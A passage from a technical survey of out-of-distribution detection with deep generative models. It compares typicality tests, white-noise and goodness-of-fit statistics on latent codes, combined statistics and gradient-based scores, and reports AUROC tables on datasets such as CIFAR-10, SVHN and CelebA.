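The annulus check did poorly on the two cases that made the 2018 finding famous, missing MNIST at every batch size and catching few SVHN batches. This surprised Nalisnick and colleagues, since the check is essentially their entropy test applied to the Gaussian, whose entropy has an exact formula. They suggest the entropy test benefits from information in the volume term, which the annulus check discards. The 2018 measurements on CIFAR-10 and SVHN support this, since the whole difference in likelihood came from that term.

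The annulus check did far better on NotMNIST, flagging 96% of the batches at M = 2 while the entropy test flagged 8%. The letters' codes must have lain at an unusual radius even though their total likelihood looked normal. Either the volume term offset the radius's effect on the likelihood, or the term varied so much between ordinary images that it hid the effect. The two tests would give nearly the same results in a flow whose volume term is the same for every input.

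These results complicate the analogy with the Gaussian shell, in which images of house numbers would lie in the empty middle. In the 2018 Glow model, their latent codes were at about the usual radius, and their high likelihood came from how the map between images and codes stretches space around them.

### Codes with the right radius

Even with a perfect map, the annulus check measures only a code's length, and many codes that a Gaussian would almost never produce have the right length. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Reconstruction Error and Typicality-Based Penalty* (Osada, Takahashi and colleagues, 2022) gives the five-dimensional example (√5, 0, 0, 0, 0), whose length is exactly √5. This code is not very unusual, since a given coordinate is that large about once in forty draws. The same construction in 3,072 dimensions has one coordinate of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros. A standard normal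 variable is that large with probability below 10⁻⁶⁶⁰, yet the annulus check would give this code a perfect score.

*Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2020) describes outliers without any extreme coordinates. Each one takes a random point (a, b) from the circle of radius √2 around the origin and repeats it to fill the whole code, as a, b, a, b, and so on. Since a² + b² = 2, the average squared coordinate is exactly 1 and the code lies exactly on the shell. Larger batches would not help the annulus check detect these codes, because they all have the same radius. The repetition would still be obvious to anyone who looked at the sequence.

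### The white-noise test

Wang and colleagues built a test that detects such repetition. They doubted that a fitted model could turn photographs into fully independent draws, which may require much more data or better models than generating plausible pictures does. So they tested for a weaker property, white noise, which they defined as a sequence whose values have variance 1 and are uncorrelated with one another.

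The researchers obtain the sequence from an autoregressive model, which predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones. They subtract the predicted mean from the actual value and divide by the typical size of the error. The resulting residuals take the place of the latent code. If the predicted means are right, the residuals of ordinary images are uncorrelated, because otherwise an earlier residual could be used to improve a later prediction. An unfamiliar image contains structure that the model does not predict, and that structure stays in the residuals. For instance, when the researchers plotted residuals of CelebA images, the faces were more visible with a model trained on CIFAR-10 than with one trained on CelebA.

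The test itself is the Box–Pierce statistic, which Box and Pierce devised in 1970 for time series. For residuals T₁, …, T_d it is

Q = d Σ ρ̂ₗ²,  with ρ̂ₗ = (1/(d − l)) Σ Tₜ Tₜ₊ₗ

Here ρ̂ₗ estimates the correlation between residuals l places apart, and Q sums over a chosen set of these lags. If the residuals are independent Gaussian draws, Q approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with a mean equal to the number of lags. A larger Q is stronger evidence that the image is out-of-distribution.

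For 32 × 32 colour images, Wang and colleagues use only the twelve lags that are multiples of 96, up to a limit of 1,200. They write each image as a sequence, row by row, with the three colour values of a pixel next to each other, so a lag of 96 compares a value with the same colour value in the pixel directly below. They chose these lags because the correlations in the residuals of SVHN images under a CIFAR-10 model peaked at multiples of 96, while the other lags contributed mostly noise.

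Under independence, Q over twelve lags has mean 12 and standard deviation 4.9. A correlation of 0.2 at just one lag adds about 3,072 × 0.04 ≈ 123 to Q. In the circle example, the correlation is 1 at every even lag, including lag 96, so Q is in the tens of thousands.

The next table gives AUROC values for deep autoregressive models. The model is PixelSNAIL for TinyImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) and PixelCNN++ for the other datasets. The two-sided test here measures distance from the median likelihood instead of the average. The compression ratio compares the model's likelihood with that of a general-purpose image compressor such as PNG, to correct for the high likelihood the model assigns to simple images.

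| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | One-sided likelihood | Two-sided likelihood | Compression ratio | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.99 | 0.85 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.15 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.93 |
| TinyImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 0.55 | 0.39 | 0.85 |
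| TinyImageNet | SVHN | 0.05 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.62 |

The white-noise test beat the two-sided test on five of the six pairs and never fell below chance. It did much worse on TinyImageNet against SVHN, but a variant that applies a linear predictor to a VAE's reconstruction errors reached 0.99 there. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, that variant reached only 0.61 or 0.64 against CelebA faces, depending on the size of the VAE's code.

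Performance fell when the unfamiliar images had the same texture as the training data and differed only in content. Wang and colleagues took CIFAR-100 and removed every class that overlaps with CIFAR-10. With PixelCNN++, the white-noise test scored 0.58, about the same as the two-sided test at 0.57. The VAE variant scored 0.84 with the smaller code, compared with 0.55 for the two-sided test on the same VAE. On three sets of artificial images with matching backgrounds, the PixelCNN++ version scored between 0.59 and 0.76. In a broader comparison of CIFAR-10 as the training data against ten other datasets, the compression ratio ranked better on average than the white-noise test under PixelCNN++. The researchers doubt that a universally effective test exists and recommend designing tests for the outliers one expects.

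The white-noise test requires less of the model than a likelihood test. It uses only the mean of each prediction and the usual size of the error, so it can work even if the rest of the predicted distribution is wrong. Correlations between neighbouring pixels are easy to learn, and the residuals of held-out CIFAR-10 images were close to white noise. Even a linear predictor worked well on most of these pairs, which suggests that the paired datasets differ mainly in low-level texture.

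### Batches of codes

If inputs arrive in batches, a test can compare the set of codes with the Gaussian. *Kullback-Leibler Divergence-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Flow-Based Generative Models* (2020) proposes fitting a Gaussian to the codes of a batch and computing the fitted Gaussian's divergence from the standard Gaussian. With models trained on FashionMNIST, this method detected batches of five NotMNIST images with an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.775 for the entropy test.

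Jiang, Sun and Yu (2022), in *Revisiting Flow Generative Models for Group-wise Out-of-Distribution Detection*, object that a small batch cannot determine how thousands of coordinates vary together. A Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions has 4.7 million variances and covariances, and the batch may contain five codes. Their alternative is to reduce the codes to single numbers in many random ways:

1. Map the batch to latent codes.
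2. Choose 50 random directions, and project every code onto each of them.
3. For each direction, measure the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance between the projected values and the standard normal distribution.
4. Average the 50 distances. A larger average is more suspicious.

Every projection of a standard Gaussian onto a line is itself standard normal, so any departure is evidence that the latent codes don't follow a standard Gaussian. For example, a two-dimensional Gaussian whose coordinates each have variance 1 but a correlation of 0.8 looks standard normal when projected onto either axis, but its variance along one diagonal is only 0.2. Cuesta-Albertos and colleagues proved in 2007 that, under mild conditions, projecting onto a single random direction almost surely distinguishes two different distributions. However, their theorem assumes the full distributions are known, and a batch of ten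 gives only ten points per direction.

The procedure above assumes that the flow fits perfectly. For imperfect flows, Jiang and colleagues replace the standard normal distribution in step 3 with the projected codes of the training images. If the flow maps ordinary images to codes off the shell, as Choi's Glow did, the reference distribution shifts accordingly. The table gives AUROC values for this second version with batches of ten, using RealNVP, a simpler flow than Glow. LSUN contains photographs of scenes.

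| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Entropy test | Fitted Gaussian | Random projections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.82 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.95 | 0.35 | 0.98 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| CIFAR-100 | CelebA | 0.46 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

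Random projections gave the most consistent results, though they were often not the best method. The fitted Gaussian, which did very well on NotMNIST, ranked SVHN batches as more ordinary than CIFAR-10 batches. None of the methods distinguished CIFAR-100 from CIFAR-10.

A better map does not always make such a test stronger, although in theory it should. Jiang and colleagues trained a small Glow and a much larger one on CIFAR-10. The larger one generated noticeably better images, but the small one was better at detecting SVHN house numbers.

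### Reconstruction error with a typicality penalty

Osada and colleagues kept the radius but combined it with a different signal. A flow is invertible on paper, so mapping an image to its code and back should return the same image. On a computer, rounding errors creep in, and the map can magnify them. If δ_z and δ_x are the numerical errors in the two directions, and Lip(f⁻¹) is the most that the inverse map stretches small distances near the code, then

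‖x − f⁻¹(f(x))‖ ≤ Lip(f⁻¹) ‖δ_z‖ + ‖δ_x‖

The argument assumes that ordinary images lie on or near a thin surface in the space of all images. The density must fall from very high on that surface to almost zero just off it, so the map stretches space a great deal there, and reconstruction errors in that region should be large. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so this is a reason to expect large errors, not a proof of them.

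Before mapping the code back to an image, the method also moves it towards the shell by λ((‖z‖ − √d)/√d)², with λ = 50 for CIFAR-10. This shift is close to zero for a code near the right radius and about 1.2 for a code at radius 63.9, the median for one kind of adversarial image (an image altered to fool a classifier). Shifting the code changes the reconstructed image, so an atypical radius adds to the reconstruction error.

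On CIFAR-10, averaged over eleven kinds of unfamiliar, noisy or adversarial images, the annulus check had an AUROC of 0.795, the plain reconstruction error 0.949 and the penalized version 0.963. On TinyImageNet, the corresponding averages were 0.887, 0.799 and 0.974. The penalty matters most in cases such as CelebA against TinyImageNet, where it raised the AUROC from 0.467 to 0.956. It cannot help when the codes have a typical length. On images from the Carlini–Wagner attack, which changes pixels very slightly, the annulus check performed at chance, with an AUROC of 0.511. Osada and colleagues divided those codes into two blocks of coordinates and found that each block had an unusual length, but the deviations cancelled in the total. The reconstruction error still separated these images, with an AUROC of 0.961.

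With CIFAR-10 as the training data, the annulus check scored 0.849 against CelebA here, while Choi and colleagues measured 0.229 in 2018 with the same kind of flow. In the newer Glow, the radii of ordinary codes peaked near 55.4, as expected. The team had trained it on shifted and mirrored copies of the images and found this essential for detection. The quality of the map therefore probably explains much of the earlier failure on CelebA. The comparison doesn't cover the house numbers in SVHN, which was not among the test sets.

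### Signal in the Noise

The entropy test loses most of its power on single inputs, because there is nothing to average. Bomatter and colleagues avoid this problem by treating one latent code as a large sample. The coordinates of a standard Gaussian are independent and follow the same normal distribution, so the code of one 32 × 32 colour image is equivalent to 3,072 independent draws from that distribution. Classical goodness-of-fit tests, which fail in the space of images, therefore apply to it.

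Signal in the Noise uses a flow-matching model and follows its velocity field backwards from the image to the noise vector. This does not require the accumulated divergence, which is the counterpart of the volume term in these models. The method then checks the noise vector for two properties that any draw from the Gaussian must have.

**Are the coordinates normally distributed?** The Anderson–Darling statistic compares the share of coordinates at or below each value with the share that a standard normal distribution predicts, and it gives extra weight to the tails. With the D coordinates sorted as z₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ z₍D₎, and Φ for the normal cumulative distribution function, it is

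S_AD = −D − Σ ((2i − 1)/D) [ln Φ(z₍ᵢ₎) + ln(1 − Φ(z₍D+1−i₎))]

The statistic increases when the distribution of the coordinates has the wrong mean, variance or shape. It covers what the annulus check measures, since a code of the wrong length has coordinates with the wrong spread. It would also catch a code with one huge coordinate and 3,071 zeros.

**Are they independent?** The Anderson–Darling statistic ignores the order of the coordinates. If one sorted the values of an ordinary code from smallest to largest, its length and its S_AD would not change, though no Gaussian would produce such a sequence. The second statistic therefore uses the power spectrum, which shows how much of the variation in the code occurs at each frequency:

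S_CV = (standard deviation of the power spectrum) / (mean of the power spectrum)

The power of white noise at each frequency follows an exponential distribution, whose standard deviation equals its mean, so the ratio is close to 1. Repeated or smooth patterns concentrate the power in a few frequencies and raise the ratio, which would exceed 15 for the sorted code.

The S_CV test is closely related to the white-noise test. If the sequence wraps around at its end, the square of S_CV equals the sum of the squared correlations at all non-zero lags, which is the Box–Pierce statistic over every lag, divided by D. Using every lag removes the need to choose lags but reduces sensitivity. A correlation of 0.2 at one lag, which moved the twelve-lag statistic by 25 standard deviations, moves S_CV² by less than two. Zero correlation is also weaker than independence, as Bomatter and colleagues acknowledge,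 so the test can miss other forms of dependence.

### Combining the two and controlling false alarms

To put the two statistics on one scale, the method converts each into a quantile, the share of held-out ordinary images with a lower value. The score is the larger of the two quantiles, so a high value on either statistic is enough to flag an image. Fitting a density to each statistic and adding the log-densities worked less well, with an AUROC of 0.915 instead of 0.946 on CIFAR-10 against SVHN.

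The larger of two quantiles is not itself a quantile. If the two statistics were independent, a threshold of 0.95 would flag 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% of ordinary images, not 5%. Bomatter and colleagues correct for this by dividing the held-out images in two. One half supplies the quantiles of the two statistics, and the other half supplies the distribution of the combined score, from which they read off the threshold for a chosen rate α. With n held-out images, they prove that with probability at least 1 − δ the true false alarm rate is at most

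α + 4√(ln(4/δ)/n) + √(ln(2/δ)/n)

This guarantee is loose. With δ = 0.05 and 5,000 held-out images, the number used in their CIFAR-10 experiments, it allows the rate to exceed α by about 15 percentage points. The larger term, which accounts for errors in the first half's quantiles, seems unnecessary. Combined scores on the second half are computed exactly as in the detector, so they already reflect those errors. Apart from ties, only the last term, 2.7 points, matters. On CIFAR-10 test images, the measured rate followed the chosen rate closely.

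### Results against likelihood and typicality

The experiments reduced CelebA faces to 32 × 32 pixels instead of enlarging the smaller images. Enlarging blurs images, and a detector can pick up the blur. An earlier detector based on diffusion models had an AUROC of 0.999 on CIFAR-10 against CelebA with enlarged images and 0.502 with reduced ones.

The typicality column in the table below shows the single-input version of the entropy test. Density of states estimation, a method by Morningstar and colleagues, combines several statistics of the model.

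| Training data | Out-of-distribution data | Typicality | Density of states | Signal in the Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.995 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

With CIFAR-10 as the training data and SVHN as the outliers, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.105, and even flagging only images with high likelihoods would have given 0.895. The codes thus contain information about SVHN's house numbers that no threshold on likelihood recovers. The gain over typicality is larger against CelebA (0.250, compared with 0.156 against SVHN), but the AUROC there is still weak at 0.671.

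Bomatter and colleagues also tried the compression correction, using PNG, and it scored 0.077 for a model trained on CelebA and tested on SVHN. Wang and colleagues had applied the same idea to PixelCNN++ and measured 1.00 on the same pair of datasets. Rankings from one kind of model do not carry over to another.

Signal in the Noise averaged 0.85 over the 19 artificial corruptions of CIFAR-10, against 0.59 for likelihood, 0.69 for typicality and 0.78 for density of states estimation. It was much better than typicality at detecting JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.44) and pixelation (0.95 against 0.57). Typicality was better on reduced contrast (0.69 against 0.60) and Gaussian noise (1.00 against 0.91). Of the two component statistics, the Anderson–Darling statistic responded more to changes in brightness, and the spectrum responded more to motion blur and pixelation.

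The method also avoids the main fault of the single-input typicality test, which rated simple CIFAR-10 photographs as the most suspicious. The method's scores were not strongly related to how well an image compresses, and most of the 150 images it ranked highest were house numbers.

### Constant backgrounds and the choice of map

The exceptions among those 150 images show a fault in the model's map from images to noise. Bomatter and colleagues displayed the noise vectors as pictures and found that some SVHN images had left checkerboard patterns, which showed up in the spectrum. Images with large areas of constant background had left visible patches, which the Anderson–Darling statistic detected. CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds left the same patches. The model had failed to turn these photographs into Gaussian noise, so the test flagged them even though they came from the training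 distribution. The researchers suspect that the network architecture, a U-Net, is the cause.

This is the same kind of failure as in the 2018 annulus check, but it affects only some of the images. Calibration on real held-out images still keeps the overall false alarm rate at the chosen level. However, the map's errors concentrate the false alarms on particular kinds of ordinary image and raise the threshold needed to hold that rate, so more OOD inputs pass. Bomatter and colleagues therefore expect a poorer map to increase missed detections.

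Even a perfect density would not determine the latent codes, because many maps share the same density. Rotating every latent code by a fixed amount leaves the Gaussian, the volume term and all likelihoods unchanged. The annulus check also gives the same result, since it uses only the radius, but the individual coordinates change, and so do both statistics of Signal in the Noise. For example, a rotation could turn the code with one coordinate of 55.4 and 3,071 zeros into a vector that looks like ordinary noise.

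Maximum likelihood training does not favor any of these rotations over the others. Flow matching selects one map in the ideal case, but its objective does not depend on how that map transforms images outside the training distribution. The patches and checkerboards are visible because this network keeps the spatial layout of an image in its noise vector. Part of the success of Signal in the Noise therefore comes from the particular map the network learns, and one could not predict that part from the density alone.

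## Tests that combine several statistics or use gradients

The entropy test uses only the sum of a flow's latent log-density and volume term, and the annulus check uses only the latent log-density. Either test can therefore discard information that would separate two datasets. For example, when Glow is trained on CelebA faces, it gives CIFAR-10 photographs and held-out faces nearly the same log-likelihood, which Nalisnick and colleagues attributed to a limitation of the models. Morningstar and colleagues plotted the two terms against each other for this pair and found the photographs noticeably separated from the faces. The differences had cancelled in the sum, so the failure to distinguish the datasets was at least partly due to the test.

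### Density of states estimation

Their method, density of states estimation, keeps several statistics for each image. For Glow there are three: the log-likelihood, the log-density of the latent code and the volume term. For a VAE, whose encoder turns an image into a distribution over codes, there are five:

- the entropy of the encoder's distribution;
- its cross-entropy with the model's overall distribution of codes;
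- the Kullback–Leibler divergence between these two distributions;
- the average log-probability that the decoder gives the image, over codes drawn from the encoder;
- an estimate of the image's log-likelihood from 16 sampled codes.

The detector then estimates how common each value is among ordinary images. For each statistic T it places a small Gaussian bump at the value of every training image and averages the bumps, a method known as kernel density estimation. With n training images, bumps of width h and φ for the standard normal density, the result is

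q(t) = (1/(nh)) Σ φ((t − T(xᵢ))/h)

For a new image, the method evaluates q at the image's value of each statistic and adds the logarithms. A low total suggests that the image is out of distribution. The threshold depends on how many validation images one is willing to wrongly reject.

The name comes from physics, where the density of states counts the configurations of a system that share a given energy. Practically no sample of a high-dimensional Gaussian has a log-density as high as the mode's, so q is almost zero there. It is also almost zero for log-densities far below the usual range, so the method treats both unusually high and unusually low values as suspicious. If log-likelihood were the only statistic, and its distribution were symmetric with a single peak, the method would rank images the same way as the single-input typicality test. With two peaks the rankings would differ, because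 a value between the peaks is rare even though it is close to the average.

Adding logarithms treats the statistics as independent. Glow's three statistics cannot be independent, because the log-likelihood is the sum of the latent log-density and the volume term, but including the log-likelihood still helps. The other two alone define a rectangle of ordinary values, and the log-likelihood cuts off the corners where both are high or both are low. A second version of the method does not assume independence. It fits a one-class support vector machine (SVM), which learns a boundary around most of the training points, to all the statistics at once.

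Both versions take their reference values from training images, so a model that had memorized those images would make ordinary new images look rare. Morningstar and colleagues found heavy memorization in both kinds of model and had to add regularization to suppress it. Their AUROC values for single images were as follows.

| Model and training data | Out-of-distribution data | One-sided likelihood | Single-input typicality | Density of states, kernel | Density of states, SVM |
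|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.931 | 0.901 | 0.998 | 0.997 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.870 | 0.973 | 0.955 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.914 | 0.848 | 0.976 | 0.995 |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.520 | 0.548 | 0.569 | 0.571 |
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.988 | 0.962 |
| Glow, CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.404 | 0.634 | 0.861 | 0.949 |

The gain over typicality is largest in the last row, the pair whose differences cancel in the likelihood. CIFAR-100 stays close to chance.

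Nobody can know in advance which statistics will matter, so Morningstar and colleagues tested what happens when some are useless. They added random numbers with the same distribution for clothing and digits to the FashionMNIST detector. Ten thousand of them lowered the AUROC by only about 1%. That many random numbers add noise with a standard deviation of about 71 nats to each image's score, so most digits must have scored worse than the clothing by well over a hundred nats to begin with. Far fewer useless statistics would hide the much smaller difference in scores between a pair like CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Adding only about 80 misleading statistics, which make every unfamiliar image look perfectly ordinary, lowered the FashionMNIST detector's AUROC by the same amount.

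### Merging p-values

The statistics above differ between flows and VAEs. Bergamin, Mattei and colleagues (2022), in *Model-agnostic out-of-distribution detection using combined statistical tests*, wanted a combination that works for any differentiable generative model. They chose two statistics. One is the single-input typicality statistic, and the other is the score statistic, which the statistician C. R. Rao introduced in 1948:

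S(x) = gᵀ I⁻¹ g,  with g = ∇_θ log p_θ(x)

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, such as the weights of its neural network. Training ends where the gradients of the training images average to roughly zero. A large g for a new image means that a small change in the weights would make that image much more probable, so the current weights fit it poorly. The Fisher information matrix I reduces the influence of weights whose gradients are large for ordinary images too. It has a row and a column for every weight, which makes it too large to store or invert, so Bergamin and colleagues keep only its diagonal and estimate that from the squared gradients of the training images. The scaling made a large difference for a hierarchical VAE trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, where the plain length of g had an AUROC of 0.101 and the score statistic had 0.986.

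To merge the two statistics, the method turns each into a p-value, the share of held-out ordinary images with a larger value, and applies a formula that Ronald Fisher published in 1925:

X² = −2 (ln p₁ + ln p₂)

If the p-values are independent, X² follows a chi-squared distribution with four degrees of freedom for ordinary images. Two moderately small p-values can combine into a smaller one, as when 0.04 and 0.06 give 0.017. But 0.04 and 0.90 give 0.16, so a large p-value from one statistic can weaken the evidence from the other. Unlike density of states estimation, Fisher's method treats only large values of the two statistics as suspicious and needs no bump width.

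Bergamin and colleagues use a Gaussian to argue that the statistics complement each other. Suppose the model is a standard Gaussian in D dimensions whose only parameter is its mean. For a batch of two inputs, the score statistic grows with ‖x₁ + x₂‖². If both inputs are drawn from this Gaussian and every coordinate is replaced by its absolute value, their lengths stay the same, so the typicality statistic does not change. Their sum gets longer because the coordinates no longer cancel. With 3,072 coordinates, the squared length of the sum averages about 10,055 instead of 6,144, a difference of 25 standard deviations. The typicality statistic works better for an input at the origin, where the score statistic is zero.

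The first half of this argument holds only when the test uses at least two inputs. For a single input, the score statistic in this example is ‖x‖², which ranks inputs exactly as Bishop's rule does, and the typicality statistic is also a function of ‖x‖². The two statistics had a correlation of −0.014 for a PixelCNN++ on held-out clothing, but this does not show that they are independent, since the correlation is also near zero in the Gaussian case, where one statistic determines the other. Better evidence is that X² closely followed the expected chi-squared distribution on ordinary images.

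The next table gives single-image AUROC values. RMSProp and Adam are standard training optimizers. The last column gives results for combining the same two statistics with kernel densities.

| Training and out-of-distribution data | Model | Typicality | Score statistic | Fisher's method | Kernel densities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | PixelCNN++ with dropout | 0.831 | 0.882 | 0.937 | 0.882 |
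| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow, RMSProp | 0.481 | 0.911 | 0.860 | 0.890 |
| FashionMNIST, MNIST | Glow, Adam | 0.699 | 0.875 | 0.884 | 0.875 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.650 | 0.707 | 0.730 | 0.724 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow, RMSProp | 0.865 | 0.794 | 0.868 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10, SVHN | Glow, Adam | 0.862 | 0.766 | 0.861 | 0.859 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | Glow, RMSProp | 0.551 | 0.580 | 0.584 | 0.584 |

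Fisher's method rarely does much better than the better of the two statistics, but it limits the drop in performance when one of them fails. With batches of two, the PixelCNN++ figure rose from 0.937 to 0.993 for MNIST and from 0.730 to 0.823 for SVHN.

Small changes in training had large effects. The two FashionMNIST Glows have almost the same likelihood on test images, 3.04 and 3.02 bits per dimension, but typicality is at chance with one and reaches an AUROC of 0.699 with the other. Two checkpoints from a single CIFAR-10 training run had equal likelihoods, but the score statistic's AUROC on SVHN was 0.794 with one and 0.689 with the other. Bergamin and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.782 on SVHN when they applied the original density-of-states statistics to their own CIFAR-10 Glow. Morningstar and colleagues had measured 0.973 on theirs.

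They also found a reason why published results on CelebA disagree so much. The faces have to be shrunk to 32 × 32 pixels, and bilinear interpolation produces soft images, while nearest-neighbour sampling, which keeps single pixels, produces sharp ones. With the RMSProp Glow trained on CIFAR-10, plain likelihood had an AUROC of 0.534 on the soft faces and 0.936 on the sharp ones, and Fisher's method went from 0.540 to 0.939. The likelihood results of Morningstar and colleagues resemble those for the sharp faces, so their high scores on CelebA may be due as much to resizing as to the choice of statistics.

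One can also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the p-values. It picks a threshold that keeps the expected share of false alarms among all flagged images below a chosen level. The procedure worked for the FashionMNIST models. With a CIFAR-10 model and levels below 0.2, it flagged only five images, and all five were in-distribution.

### The gradient-norm score

Another score uses the gradient with respect to the image instead of the weights. Grathwohl and colleagues introduced it in 2019 under the name approximate mass:

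−‖∂ log p(x)/∂x‖

A point can have a high density but little probability around it if the density falls quickly in all directions. Where log p has slope g, moving about 1/g downhill cuts the density by a factor of e. A gentler slope therefore suggests that a high density extends further, over a region that could hold more probability.

That inference fails at a peak, where the slope is zero however narrow the peak is. For the standard Gaussian, the length of the gradient equals ‖x‖, which is zero at the origin, so the empty centre gets the best typicality score. All other points are also ranked as they are under Bishop's rule. The inference also fails where the density is low and flat. For the Cauchy distribution, whose density is proportional to 1/(1 + x²), the slope of the log-density has size 1 at x = 1 but only 0.02 at x = 100, so the extreme outlier gets the better score.

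In *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?*, Viviers, Valiuddin and colleagues (2024) tested the score on covariate shift, by which they mean changes in imaging conditions, such as noise, blur or poor contrast, that leave the content the same as in the training data. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, with an extra penalty on the length of the gradient, and tested it on 19 kinds of corruption at five levels of severity.

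Because likelihood and gradient length fail on different corruptions, they combined them in a normalized score distance. It subtracts from each quantity its average over ordinary images, divides by the standard deviation, takes the absolute value and adds the two results. Deviations in either direction therefore count. The AUROC values for Glow were:

| Corruption | Severity | One-sided likelihood | Gradient norm | Normalized score distance |
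|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 1 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian noise | 5 | 1.000 | 0.005 | 1.000 |
| Gaussian blur | 1 | 0.443 | 0.554 | 0.487 |
| Gaussian blur | 5 | 0.052 | 0.855 | 0.820 |
| Reduced contrast | 5 | 0.022 | 0.912 | 0.910 |
| Average of all 19 kinds | 1–5 | 0.577 | 0.416 | 0.693 |

The Cauchy failure occurred in practice with noisy images, which were very improbable even though the log-density around them was flatter than around ordinary photographs. Blurred images had high likelihoods, and the log-density around them was steep, as expected from the argument for approximate mass.

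Viviers and colleagues also built CovariateFlow, a model for this task. It splits an image into a blurred version and the remaining fine detail, and learns the density of the detail given the blurred version. Changes in noise or sharpness alter the relationship between the two even when the content is the same. With the combined score, CovariateFlow averaged 0.749 on the corrupted CIFAR-10 images and 0.723 on corrupted images from a 200-class version of ImageNet, where Glow reached 0.645. The best diffusion-based method in the comparison, which measures how well a model reconstructs an image from a noisy copy, scored 0.675 and 0.629 on the same two datasets.

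It is hard to tell how much the gradient adds, because the experiments compare the combined score only with one-sided scores. Much of the gain might come from taking absolute values. The two-sided likelihood test of Bomatter and colleagues did about as well on corrupted CIFAR-10 images without a gradient, though on a different kind of model. Computing the gradient also requires a backward pass through the network for every image, which takes time and memory.

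### SCOPED

The failure at the peak suggests a repair: compare the steepness of the density with its curvature. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2025), in *SCOPED*, do this with the ratio

T(x) = ‖∇ log p(x)‖² / κ(x)

where κ(x) is minus the sum of the second derivatives of log p in each coordinate. For any sufficiently smooth density, the numerator and the denominator have the same average over samples. In the standard Gaussian the ratio is ‖x‖²/d. It is zero at the origin and very close to 1 on the shell, with a standard deviation of 0.026 for 3,072 coordinates, so here it amounts to the annulus check.

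For a more complicated distribution, equal averages do not guarantee that each sample's ratio is near 1. Even in a Gaussian whose coordinates have different spreads, a coordinate with standard deviation 0.1 counts a hundred times as much as one with standard deviation 1. If an image distribution varies least in its fine details, those details will dominate the ratio.

Diffusion models suit this test because they directly learn the gradient of the log-density of noisy images at every noise level. SCOPED adds noise to the image, runs the network to get the gradient, and estimates the curvature from one further derivative along a random direction. It does this at two noise levels, steps 1 and 300 of the diffusion schedule. At each level, it fits a kernel density to the ratios of in-distribution images, as density of states estimation does. It then scores the image by the rarer of its two values.

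The table compares its AUROC values with those of DiffPath, which traces each image's path to noise in ten steps, and with earlier results for Glow.

| In-distribution data | Out-of-distribution data | SCOPED | DiffPath | Typicality, Glow | Density of states, Glow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.814 | 0.910 | 0.870 | 0.955 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.940 | 0.897 | 0.848 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.477 | 0.590 | 0.548 | 0.571 |
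| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.971 | 0.939 | 0.970 | 0.962 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.925 | 0.998 | 0.634 | 0.949 |
| Average of nine pairs | | 0.892 | 0.918 | 0.832 | 0.928 |

SCOPED's main advantage is speed. It takes the equivalent of four network evaluations, which can run in parallel, while DiffPath takes ten in sequence and computing a diffusion model's likelihood takes about a thousand. A version of SCOPED with one noise level takes two and still averages 0.884.

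These results probably don't measure typicality, though. Every row used the same model, which was trained only on CelebA faces. When CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data, the ratio describes how photographs of animals and vehicles relate to a density of faces, and there is no theoretical reason to expect a value near 1. The kernel density still makes the ratio a useful feature, but its usefulness depends on the noise level. At step 200 alone, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 was 0.964 against SVHN and 0.280 against CelebA; at step 300, they were 0.774 and 0.867.

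Barkley and colleagues also multiply the ratio by the sign of the sum of the gradient's coordinates, to resolve what they describe as an ambiguity of sign. That sum shows whether the log-density would rise or fall if every pixel became slightly brighter, which is separate information that the theory does not use. Multiplying by the sign raised the AUROC, averaged over 25 pairs of noise levels, from 0.810 to 0.842. But for steps 1 and 300, it raised the AUROC for CelebA against CIFAR-10 from 0.602 to 0.924 and lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 from 0.863 to 0.468. Barkley and colleagues stress that they chose the noise levels using only in-distribution data, but testing whether the sign helps requires out-of-distribution data.

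On data from simulated robots, the same test perfectly separated different tasks, such as standing and walking. It also had an AUROC of 1.000 when two controllers had learned the same task from different random seeds, a difference many users would not want a detector to flag.

### Likelihoods at many nodes of a circuit

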